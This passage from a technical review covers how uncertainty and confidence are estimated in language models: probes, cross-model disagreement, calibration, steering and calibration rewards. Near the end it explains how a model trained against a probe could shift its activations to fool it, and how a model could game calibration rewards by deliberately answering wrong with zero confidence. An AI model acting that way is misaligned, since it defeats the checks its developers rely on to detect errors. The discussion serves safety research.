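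Total uncertainty is the variation among a model's own answers plus the gap, which is the model's disagreement with other models minus that variation. The variation cancels out, so the final score measures only how much the model's answers differ from those of other models.

The experiments used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. To keep the number of samples equal, the researchers compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than own variation on all ten main tasks, with gains of 0.13 to 0.15 on three of them. On SimpleQA, using total uncertainty instead of own variation raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the least own variation, where resampling doesn't help, wrong answers had a significantly larger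 model gap than right ones.

The practical benefit is smaller than you would expect from the AUROC gains. If the system answers only the 80% of questions it is least uncertain about, switching from the model's own variation to total uncertainty cuts the error rate from 33.8% to 30.8% on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts. The error rate falls from 31.0% to 29.8% on TriviaQA, but it rises from 25% to 27% on TruthfulQA.

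The method works best when a question has one right answer, because models then agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. It works badly for summaries, because two good summaries can differ a great deal.

Gorbett and Jana propose a cheaper check, in which a second model reads the answer once and writes nothing. For an answer of T tokens, they measure the second model's surprise as

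perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p₂(token))

where p₂ is the probability that the second model gives to each token of the answer. If it gives a one-token answer a probability of 2%, the perplexity is 50. On MMLU this had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Methods that make the second model write its own answers can do better still, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much.

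A second model helps most when the first model's own signals are poor. The largest gain came when Qwen2.5 7B checked OLMo 7B's answers, where AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90. But Qwen was right on 72% of those questions and OLMo on only 56%, so a user could have asked Qwen instead. On trivia questions with a source text, checking Llama 3 8B with Qwen gave an AUROC of 0.77, lower than the 0.89 from Llama's own perplexity.

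### Errors that models share

Different models learn from similar text, so they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models choose the same wrong option far more often than chance, and that the overlap is greater between accurate models and between models from the same company. If this pattern continues, disagreement between models will become less useful for detecting wrong answers as models improve.

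In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote doesn't identify which one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing models from different families helps so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

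p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, the average found within model families for one type of probe, this joint rate is 9.8%. With a correlation of 0.26, the average across families, it is still 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 10% helps more, reducing the joint rate to 4.2% even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

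In tests on 15 open models, the actual rate was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. A second type of probe gave 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairing models from different families did not reliably help. A detector trained on both models' activations to find false claims that both accept had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some errors that models share, even without an answer key. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", each must be wrong about one of the claims. But the check misses the error if a model accepts only the false claim, because the model hasn't contradicted itself.

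Selecting models for diversity does somewhat better than choosing by family. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under a majority vote, compared with 15.4 for other groups at the same coverage. When four of the five models had to agree, the difference disappeared, with both figures at about 5. Requiring stronger agreement reduced errors much more than diversity did, but left more questions unanswered.

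### How researchers train and test a probe

A probe reads the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B that list has 4,096 entries. Most probes are a logistic regression:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each entry and b is a constant. Training usually goes as follows.

1. The model answers thousands of questions, and researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
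2. They record the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
3. They fit w and b so that the output is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. They repeat this for other layers and choose the best one by cross-validation. This means splitting the data into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and rotating.
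5. They test the chosen probe on questions that played no part in fitting it or choosing the layer.

All answers to the same question must go in the same set, training or test. If ten answers to one question are divided between the two, the probe can score well by recognising the question. The probe should also be compared with a simple classifier trained only on the words of the question, because a probe that does no better may only be detecting the topic. Testing it on a different kind of question matters too, since it will be used on such questions once deployed.

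### Probes in forecasting and mathematics

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) tested probes on models that forecast news events. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, writes out its reasoning and then states a probability. Forecasts it stated with about 93% probability were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% were right 44% of the time. The study also tested two general models from the GLM family.

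| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe halved the ECE but ranked answers no better than stated confidence did. The lower ECE is weaker evidence for probes than it looks, because the probe learned from thousands of marked forecasts and the stated confidence was not corrected using them. Rescaling the stated confidence with the same forecasts might have closed much of the gap in ECE.

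The GLM results are better evidence of extra information because the probes also improved the ranking there. In some cases, the reasoning had revealed the answer or a probability before the point where the probe read it, which could have given the probe an unfair advantage. Excluding those cases raised GLM-4.5-Air's AUROC gain from 0.092 to 0.110. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it cut the gain from 0.099 to 0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

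The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from news sources outside its training data, but its calibration got worse. On sports questions, its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, its ECE rose to 0.140, about three times its original 0.044, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

The researchers also trained probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on harder competition problems. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best alternative. For a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. These results support using probes to rank answers in mathematics, but stated confidence can match a probe's calibration after rescaling. For the second model, rescaled stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, lower than the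 probe's 0.143.

Probes can also be used before the model starts answering. On Eternis-Forecaster, probes applied at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. A system could use their scores to decide whether to fetch more evidence or pass the question to a stronger model before generating a long answer.

### A probe detects what its labels describe

A probe can be nearly perfect at what it learned to detect and still be useless for predicting wrong answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five small models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. They then trained a probe to distinguish the altered problems from the originals.

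The probe detected the alteration with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 for kinds of error that were missing from its training data, so it wasn't just recognising particular wrong numbers. But the same probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the alteration would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' stated confidence didn't help either. It was almost always extremely high or extremely low, and answers at the two extremes were wrong about equally often.

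Intervening when the probe flagged a problem brought small gains at best. One method sampled several continuations and kept the one with the least sign of corruption. On Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected four answers and made no right answers wrong. Another method, recomputing the suspect step, made right answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones.

The study shows that a model's activations can contain clear evidence of bad input even when its answer contains no sign of doubt. It doesn't rule out using activations to predict failure, because the probe was trained on labels for corruption. A probe trained on whether the final answer was right might have done better.

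Labels are also an issue in Ghosh and colleagues' October study, whose probes predicted agreement between samples, not correctness. On factual questions, the probes often appeared to work after only one or two layers, but in 9 of 11 tests, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth. The probe at the best later layer beat the word classifier in all 11 tests, although choosing the best of 21 depths after seeing the results inflates the probe's score.

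Whether a probe or semantic entropy works better depends on the kind of error. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on the model's final activations averaged an AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, and it did worse when its training questions came from other datasets. On TruthfulQA, where models repeat the same misconception, *The Confidence Manifold* reports 0.77 to 0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy. Probes are most promising for consistent errors, provided their marked training examples resemble the questions the model will be asked. None of these results shows that the activations a probe reads cause the model's confidence. Testing that requires causal experiments.

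### Signals that ignore the answer

Xia and colleagues found that a signal can score well on both AUROC and ECE by picking up which questions are hard, without taking any account of the answer. They simulated questions whose chance of a right answer was spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and used that chance as the confidence in every answer to the question. This signal had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it would give two conflicting answers to the same question the same confidence.

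They therefore tested real signals for three further properties:

- Robustness means that confidence stays the same when the prompt changes in wording but not in meaning.
- Stability means that it stays the same for answers with the same meaning.
- Sensitivity means that it changes when the answer's meaning changes.

Most signals did well on the first two. Across ten wordings of the instruction, stated confidence varied by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on the two tests above, and answer probability by 5 or 6. Ghosh and colleagues changed the whole format of the confidence question instead of a few words of the instruction, so their findings don't contradict these. Stated confidence will also vary little if the model nearly always gives the same high number.

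On SciQ, stated confidence changed by only about 3 percentage points more when the answer's meaning changed than when the same answer was reworded. The probe applied only to the question had the best overall average rank of the ten methods, but it scored zero on this measure of sensitivity because its output can't depend on the answer. The probe applied to the finished answer scored 21 points on SciQ and 10 on PopQA.

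A probe on the question is enough to decide whether a model should attempt it or send it to a stronger model. Choosing between candidate answers, or checking one before acting on it, requires a signal that depends on the answer itself. Xia and colleagues left out agreement between samples because their test itself needs several samples.

### Rescaling confidence after the fact

Developers can often repair a signal's calibration without touching the model. They take a set of marked answers and learn a function that turns each raw score into a better probability. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks, has one adjustable number, T. For the confidence c that an answer is right, it computes

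new c = 1 / (1 + exp(−s/T)), where s = ln(c / (1 − c))

With T = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, 95% becomes 81%, and 60% becomes 55%. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the marked answers.

Temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a model that is right only 30% of the time when it says 50%. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts the scores:

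new c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

With a = 0.5 and b = −1, 95% becomes 62% and 50% becomes 27%. The raw score s can be any number, so Platt scaling can also turn semantic entropy into a probability.

In Xia and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling of answer probability cut the ECE on PopQA from 0.39 to 0.28 but raised it slightly on SciQ, from 0.08 to 0.10. AUROC stayed at 0.84 on PopQA and 0.68 on SciQ.

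Rescaling can't change AUROC because both functions are strictly increasing (for Platt scaling, when a is positive). The answers keep the same order by confidence, so the error rate at any fixed coverage also stays the same. If only 62% of the answers given 95% confidence are right, rescaling can lower their confidence to 62% so that a program doesn't trust them too much, but it can't identify which ones are wrong.

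Some rescaling methods are exceptions because they can change how answers rank by confidence. Isotonic regression can give two different scores the same new value, and these ties may shift AUROC slightly. Temperature scaling over several answer options keeps the model's preferred option for each question but can change the order of the questions. Rescaling each subject separately can improve the ranking because it adds information about the subject. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time in law, while those given with 80% confidence are right 85% of the time in trivia, separate rescaling moves the trivia answers above the legal ones.

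### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Someone deciding which answers to accept may not need calibrated probabilities. For any signal, they can use answers already marked right or wrong to choose a threshold and attach a statistical guarantee to it.

Suppose a company wants no more than 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, and wants at most a 5% risk of setting a threshold that breaks this limit. It collects marked answers that played no part in training or rescaling the signal. For a given threshold, it counts the n answers above it and the k of those that are wrong. It then finds the highest true error rate p that is still compatible with so few errors, by solving

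P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if the error rate is p) = 0.05

If 200 answers score above 0.95 and 4 are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the upper limit is about 4.5%, so the 0.95 threshold passes. If 260 answers score above 0.90 and 9 are wrong, the observed rate is 3.5% but the upper limit is about 6%, so the 0.90 threshold fails.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best would break the guarantee, because one might pass by luck. A simple remedy is to list the thresholds in advance, start with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. Here the company would use 0.95 and accept fewer answers than it would at 0.90.

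Certifying a 5% error limit takes at least 59 accepted answers, even if none are wrong, and a 1% limit takes at least 299. The guarantee covers only questions of the same kind as the marked ones. It also applies only to the average over accepted answers, so legal answers could be wrong 15% of the time if accurate trivia answers keep the average below the limit. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* set its entropy thresholds on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and it likewise warns that users must reset them for each domain.

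For some signals, no threshold keeps the error rate low enough. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 21% of the answers it gave with a stated confidence of 100, the strictest possible threshold. Reducing those errors requires either a second signal (such as another sample, another model or a probe) or a model that states its confidence differently.

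## How does a model produce the confidence it states, and can that process be corrected?

The models studied so far seem to form the confidence they state as soon as they complete an answer, then retrieve it later if a prompt asks for it. Researchers can raise or lower this stated confidence by changing a few internal components, and they can train a model to state better-calibrated numbers. Training has produced better results so far, but neither approach reliably detects wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

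### Testing what causes confidence

A successful probe shows that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) distinguishes probing, which measures correlation, from changing an activation, which tests cause. Suppose a model's activations encode that a question is about chess, and the model is usually right about chess. A probe could then predict correctness from the topic, even if the topic doesn't affect the model's stated confidence.

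Researchers use three main tools to test for causes:

- Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into a run on a different input. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the activation carries information that the model uses.
- Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs, often the average for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence ones. If stated confidence rises and falls with the amount added, that direction influences it.
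- Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing its output with an average. If the behaviour weakens, the component was helping to produce it.

### When the model computes its confidence

A model could work out its confidence only when asked for it, by looking back at the question and answer, or it could compute its confidence while answering and store it for later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested these two explanations, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

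Their prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a new line, and then a request to choose a confidence category. A language model's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens, so any information about confidence in the activations at the new line must have formed before the request. The researchers steered the model at several positions in this text.

| Position | Did steering change stated confidence? | Layers with the largest effect |
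|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | No | |
| First token of the answer | No | |
| Last token of the answer | Yes | |
| New line after the answer | Yes | 21–25 |
| Next token after the new line | No | |
| Final colon, just before the confidence | Yes | 30–35 |

The effect appears in earlier layers at the new line than at the final colon, which fits the storage explanation. Patching gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages, stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the new line alone recovered part of the confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered almost none.

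Swapping activations between questions is more convincing, because it tests whether the new line only stores the answer. The researchers took the activation at the new line from a low-confidence question and put it into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts.

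Finally, they blocked particular tokens from reading others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from reading the question and answer changed the output about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. Stopping it from reading the new line changed the output about 21% of the time.

This is good evidence for a stored signal, but 21% is small. With the longer prompt, blocking the same path had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe retrieval as the dominant route but do not rule out others. They found the same overall pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, however, ablating the new line alone had little effect, because the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

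The experiments also show why probe results need causal tests. Probes could decode both correctness and stated confidence from the token after the new line, but steering and patching there had no effect.

### More than token probabilities, but not more accurate

The DeepMind results suggest that stated confidence is more than a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the new line explained 38%. Steering at the colon before the answer had no effect, even though the activations there determine the probabilities of the answer's first token.

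The researchers interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a probe can draw on thousands of activation values and the alternative had only six numbers. More importantly, explaining the confidence a model states is different from explaining whether its answer is right. Whatever the extra information is, it didn't make stated confidence better at finding errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75 on these questions).

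In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for an explanation in the geometry of the activations. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. They compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

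They conclude that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states. This is plausible, but the near-zero cosine alone is weak evidence, since two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. A second comparison is more informative. It used the difference between average activations at high and low confidence, and the same difference for high and low accuracy. The cosine between these two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. Asking for confidence in a separate step may therefore help, although the cosine doesn't measure calibration.

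### Does internal confidence control abstention?

If a model's internal confidence also determines whether it answers, correcting that confidence could prevent wrong answers as well as change the confidence stated with them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. They measured confidence in the first round, using token probabilities recalibrated with temperature scaling. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second far better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

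In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after accounting for token probabilities. However, it was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

To test for causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. The table gives the results at the two extremes of steering, calculated from the reported coverage and accuracy.

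| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 |
| Steered towards low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 |

Steering greatly affects whether the model answers, but it is a poor way to remove errors. Going from the first row to the second prevents 29 wrong answers but also loses 30 right ones, so the accuracy of the answers given rises only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

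Kumaran, Daw and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. That split is close to circular because they measure the shift as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining, and the model abstains whenever abstaining is the most probable option. The 59.5-point swing in abstention is much stronger evidence than the split.

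Another result explains why steering is so poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence, but a probe on the same activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59 at best. Gemma's calibrated confidence did about as well, at 0.62.

This limits any correction that works only by reading or amplifying that signal. Such a correction could lower Gemma's confidence to match its accuracy, but would lower it almost as much for right answers as for wrong ones. The limit was found in one model, on hard multiple-choice questions, before the model had answered, and it isn't universal. GPT-4o's calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on questions of the same kind, and probes on finished answers have scored much higher than 0.59 in other studies.

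### A circuit for overconfidence

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. A circuit is a small set of these components that together produce a particular behaviour. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits that inflate stated confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

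Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and ran the rating step again. They kept the cases where the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced which components caused the difference. The components with a real effect were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across question sets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

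When the researchers replaced the model's wrong answers, its preference for high confidence fell by about the same amount on average, whether or not the replacement was correct. In one example, the model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", and the replacements were the correct answer ("politician"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). The average drops on the paper's scale were 8.5 for correct answers, 7.7 for plausible wrong answers and 8.7 for unrelated phrases. In these cases the circuit responds to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is right.

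This explains only some confident errors. In other cases, the correct answer raised the model's confidence, and the circuit in those cases shared none of its ten most important components with the first.

### Circuits that decide whether to answer

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch it off. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

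An error can occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the particular fact. This fits the confident errors that users see, such as an invented paper attributed to a real researcher. The evidence is a set of worked examples in one model, so it doesn't show what share of errors arises this way.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied more models but a narrower failure, which is answering questions that have no answer. They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. For each question, they compared the model's highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins a reply such as "I don't know":

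margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. A median of 5.2% of components could not be switched off without changing the margin. Of these, the components that favour answering tend to come in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

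With the abstaining components amplified by up to three times, the models answered 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but declined 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%. The two changes are almost equal in size, so amplification makes a model more cautious but no better at recognising which questions to decline.

The components also don't divide cleanly into two opposing groups. Removing those that supposedly favour answering made the model switch from abstaining to answering far more often (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These components seem to carry information about whether a question has an answer, rather than simply pushing the model to give one.

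Training a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components worked better than amplifying the circuit. The classifier decided correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and it cut wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13%. Part of that gain probably comes from training on labelled examples. The classifier's AUROC was on average 0.026 higher than that of HaMI, an earlier detector that also uses labels and the model's activations. Nguyen and colleagues note that their account doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most of the errors in tests such as SimpleQA.

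### Correcting confidence by steering

Steering has a large effect on stated confidence. In Miao and Ungar's tests, it moved the average confidence stated by the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 88% down to 11%, or up to 96%. To improve calibration, they let the model answer normally, used a probe to estimate its accuracy, and then steered its stated confidence to match that estimate in a separate run. They report that calibration improved four- to sevenfold in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families.

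Steering a model while it solved the problem lowered its accuracy, and answering in a separate run avoids this. But the confidence that the steered model states can't contain more information about the answer than the probe does, so a developer with access to the activations could show users the probe's number directly.

Zhao and colleagues steer only the ten most important components of their circuit, and only while the model states its confidence. This leaves the answers unchanged and adds negligible computation. The table compares this method with Platt scaling of the original stated confidence.

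| Model and questions | ECE, original | ECE, best steering | ECE, Platt scaling | Brier score, original | Brier score, best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.265 | 0.242 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 | 0.485 | 0.159 |

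Steering greatly reduces ECE, but Platt scaling gives a lower ECE in all four comparisons and doesn't need access to the model's internals. Zhao and colleagues present steering as evidence about the circuit, not as the best way to calibrate a model.

The Brier scores suggest that much of the gain comes from lowering confidence across all answers. Qwen was right on only about a fifth of the NQOpen questions, and stating 20% every time would have scored about 0.16, the same as steering. On PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut Llama's ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Because the answers hadn't changed, the confidence had almost certainly become less informative. Steering of this kind can remove confident errors by lowering confidence in correct answers too, which a developer could do more easily by relabelling the stated confidence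 levels.

Correcting the answers themselves is harder still. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe that detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-3B with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on right ones. They then tried to use the probe to improve accuracy:

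- Steering away from the probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and strong steering lowered it by 6 in the smaller of two models.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score from 12 attempts gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points.
- Blending in activations from a correct solution in equal parts reduced accuracy from 65% to zero.

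Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The tests were small, and the last one is weak evidence because mixing activations from two texts could break the computation regardless of what those activations encode. The failure to beat a majority vote is more informative, and suggests that the probe is much better at recognising hard problems than at choosing among attempts at the same problem.

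### Training the model to state what a probe reads

A developer can also use a probe once, to produce training data, and then discard it. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, did this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B:

1. They trained a probe on answers to 10,000 trivia questions, reading the activations just before the final answer.
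2. The model answered training questions 20 times each, with its reasoning and a stated confidence.
3. They replaced every stated confidence with the probe's estimate and left the answers alone.
4. A second model rejected texts whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35%.
5. They fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining texts.

In one example, the model named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture and gave 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66%, so the training text kept York as the answer and changed the stated confidence to 66%.

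The table shows results on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and averages over three other sets of factual questions.

| Model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Accuracy, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 27.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, original | 0.247 | 0.634 | 0.636 | 21.3% |
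| Ministral-3-8B, trained | 0.029 | 0.140 | 0.783 | 23.2% |

This is the strongest result for correction so far, because both calibration and discrimination improved and accuracy didn't fall. The small gain in accuracy came from starting with the base model, not from the new confidence numbers. Rescaling Qwen's original confidence with isotonic regression on TriviaQA left an ECE of 0.274 on the other datasets, more than twice that of the trained model. Fine-tuning on the same kind of texts without replacing the confidence numbers left the ECE at 0.522.

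The improvement is also more than a uniform drop in confidence. If Qwen had stated its exact average accuracy on each of the three other sets, its Brier score would have been about 0.17. The trained model scored 0.147 without being given those averages. A competing method, ConfTuner, trains the stated number with the Brier score and did slightly better on this measure (0.136) and on AUROC (0.815). However, its final confidence was less consistent with the confidence given during its reasoning. The two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of the replies that gave both, compared with 0.1% for the probe-trained model.

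The trained model inherits the probe's weaknesses. Among answers to the same question, the probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC of only about 0.65, so it mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Xi and colleagues also looked at multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered. The probe gave those answers an average confidence of 67%, and neither it nor the trained model could identify them as errors. The probe's ranking carried over from trivia to mathematics, but its probabilities did not.

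Correcting a model's stated confidence through fine-tuning requires access to its weights and many sampled answers to build the training data. After that, users get the corrected confidence through an ordinary text interface with no extra computation.

Probes work better after the model has answered, but generating the answer more than doubles the computation needed for an estimate. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) therefore trains a second predictor to estimate the later probe's score from activations recorded before the answer. In five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, this raised the average AUROC on factual questions from 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.76 for the probe that reads the finished answer. On mathematics the gain was smaller, from 0.63 to 0.65.

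A few hundred training examples were enough to get most of the benefit. The predictor also worked on new question sets of the same type, but did much worse on different types, such as when moved from factual recall to mathematics. It doesn't change the confidence the model states to users.

### Would a probe survive training against it?

Developers might want to go further and reward a model during training according to a probe's score. The danger is that the model could learn to change the score without becoming more accurate. A linear probe computes its probability from a weighted sum of activations. To move the probability from 30% to 90%, the model only has to raise that sum by

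ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.3/0.7) = 3.04

The steering experiments show that shifting a model's activations in one direction can change its stated confidence a great deal without changing its answer, so a model could make such a shift itself.

Current methods mostly avoid the problem. Xi and colleagues freeze the probe and use it only to write fixed training labels, so training doesn't reward the model for fooling it. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps updating its probe as the model changes, but prevents the probe's training from adjusting the model. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) changes activations in response to a probe instead of retraining the model, which raises a similar difficulty. It changes activations only in layers after the one the probe reads, because earlier changes would alter the probe's input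 and could make its score unreliable.

These precautions are sensible, but they don't show that a probe would remain accurate if a model were rewarded based on the probe's score. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such training might help models act on their internal error signals, but they didn't test it. A direct test would train a model this way, grade a new set of its answers, and compare the old probe with a new one fitted to the trained model. If only the old probe had become less accurate, developers could solve the problem by refitting it regularly. If the new probe was also less accurate than the old one had been before training, the training would have made the information harder to read, and developers would have lost a way to detect confident errors.

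## Which training rewards make accurate confidence the best policy?

A model maximizes its expected reward by stating accurate confidence when the reward is a proper scoring rule for that confidence. The reward for a wrong answer must also never exceed the reward for a right answer given with the same confidence. Otherwise, the model can get a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. Rewards that meet both conditions have greatly improved calibration in small models, usually with little loss of accuracy.

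These rewards depend on whether the answer was right, so a model can't raise them just by shifting the activations that a probe reads. But it can sometimes raise them by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly accurate for that answer.

### The expected reward

Suppose a model answers a question and states confidence c. It earns f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, given everything the model can detect about it. The expected reward is

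E = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

The model chooses its stated confidence, c, and its choice of answer determines p, the probability that the answer is correct. For any answer, a good reward has its highest expected value when c = p, and this maximum is greater for answers with a higher p.

Training on correctness alone sets f = 1 and g = 0, so the expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states.

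### RLCR: correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

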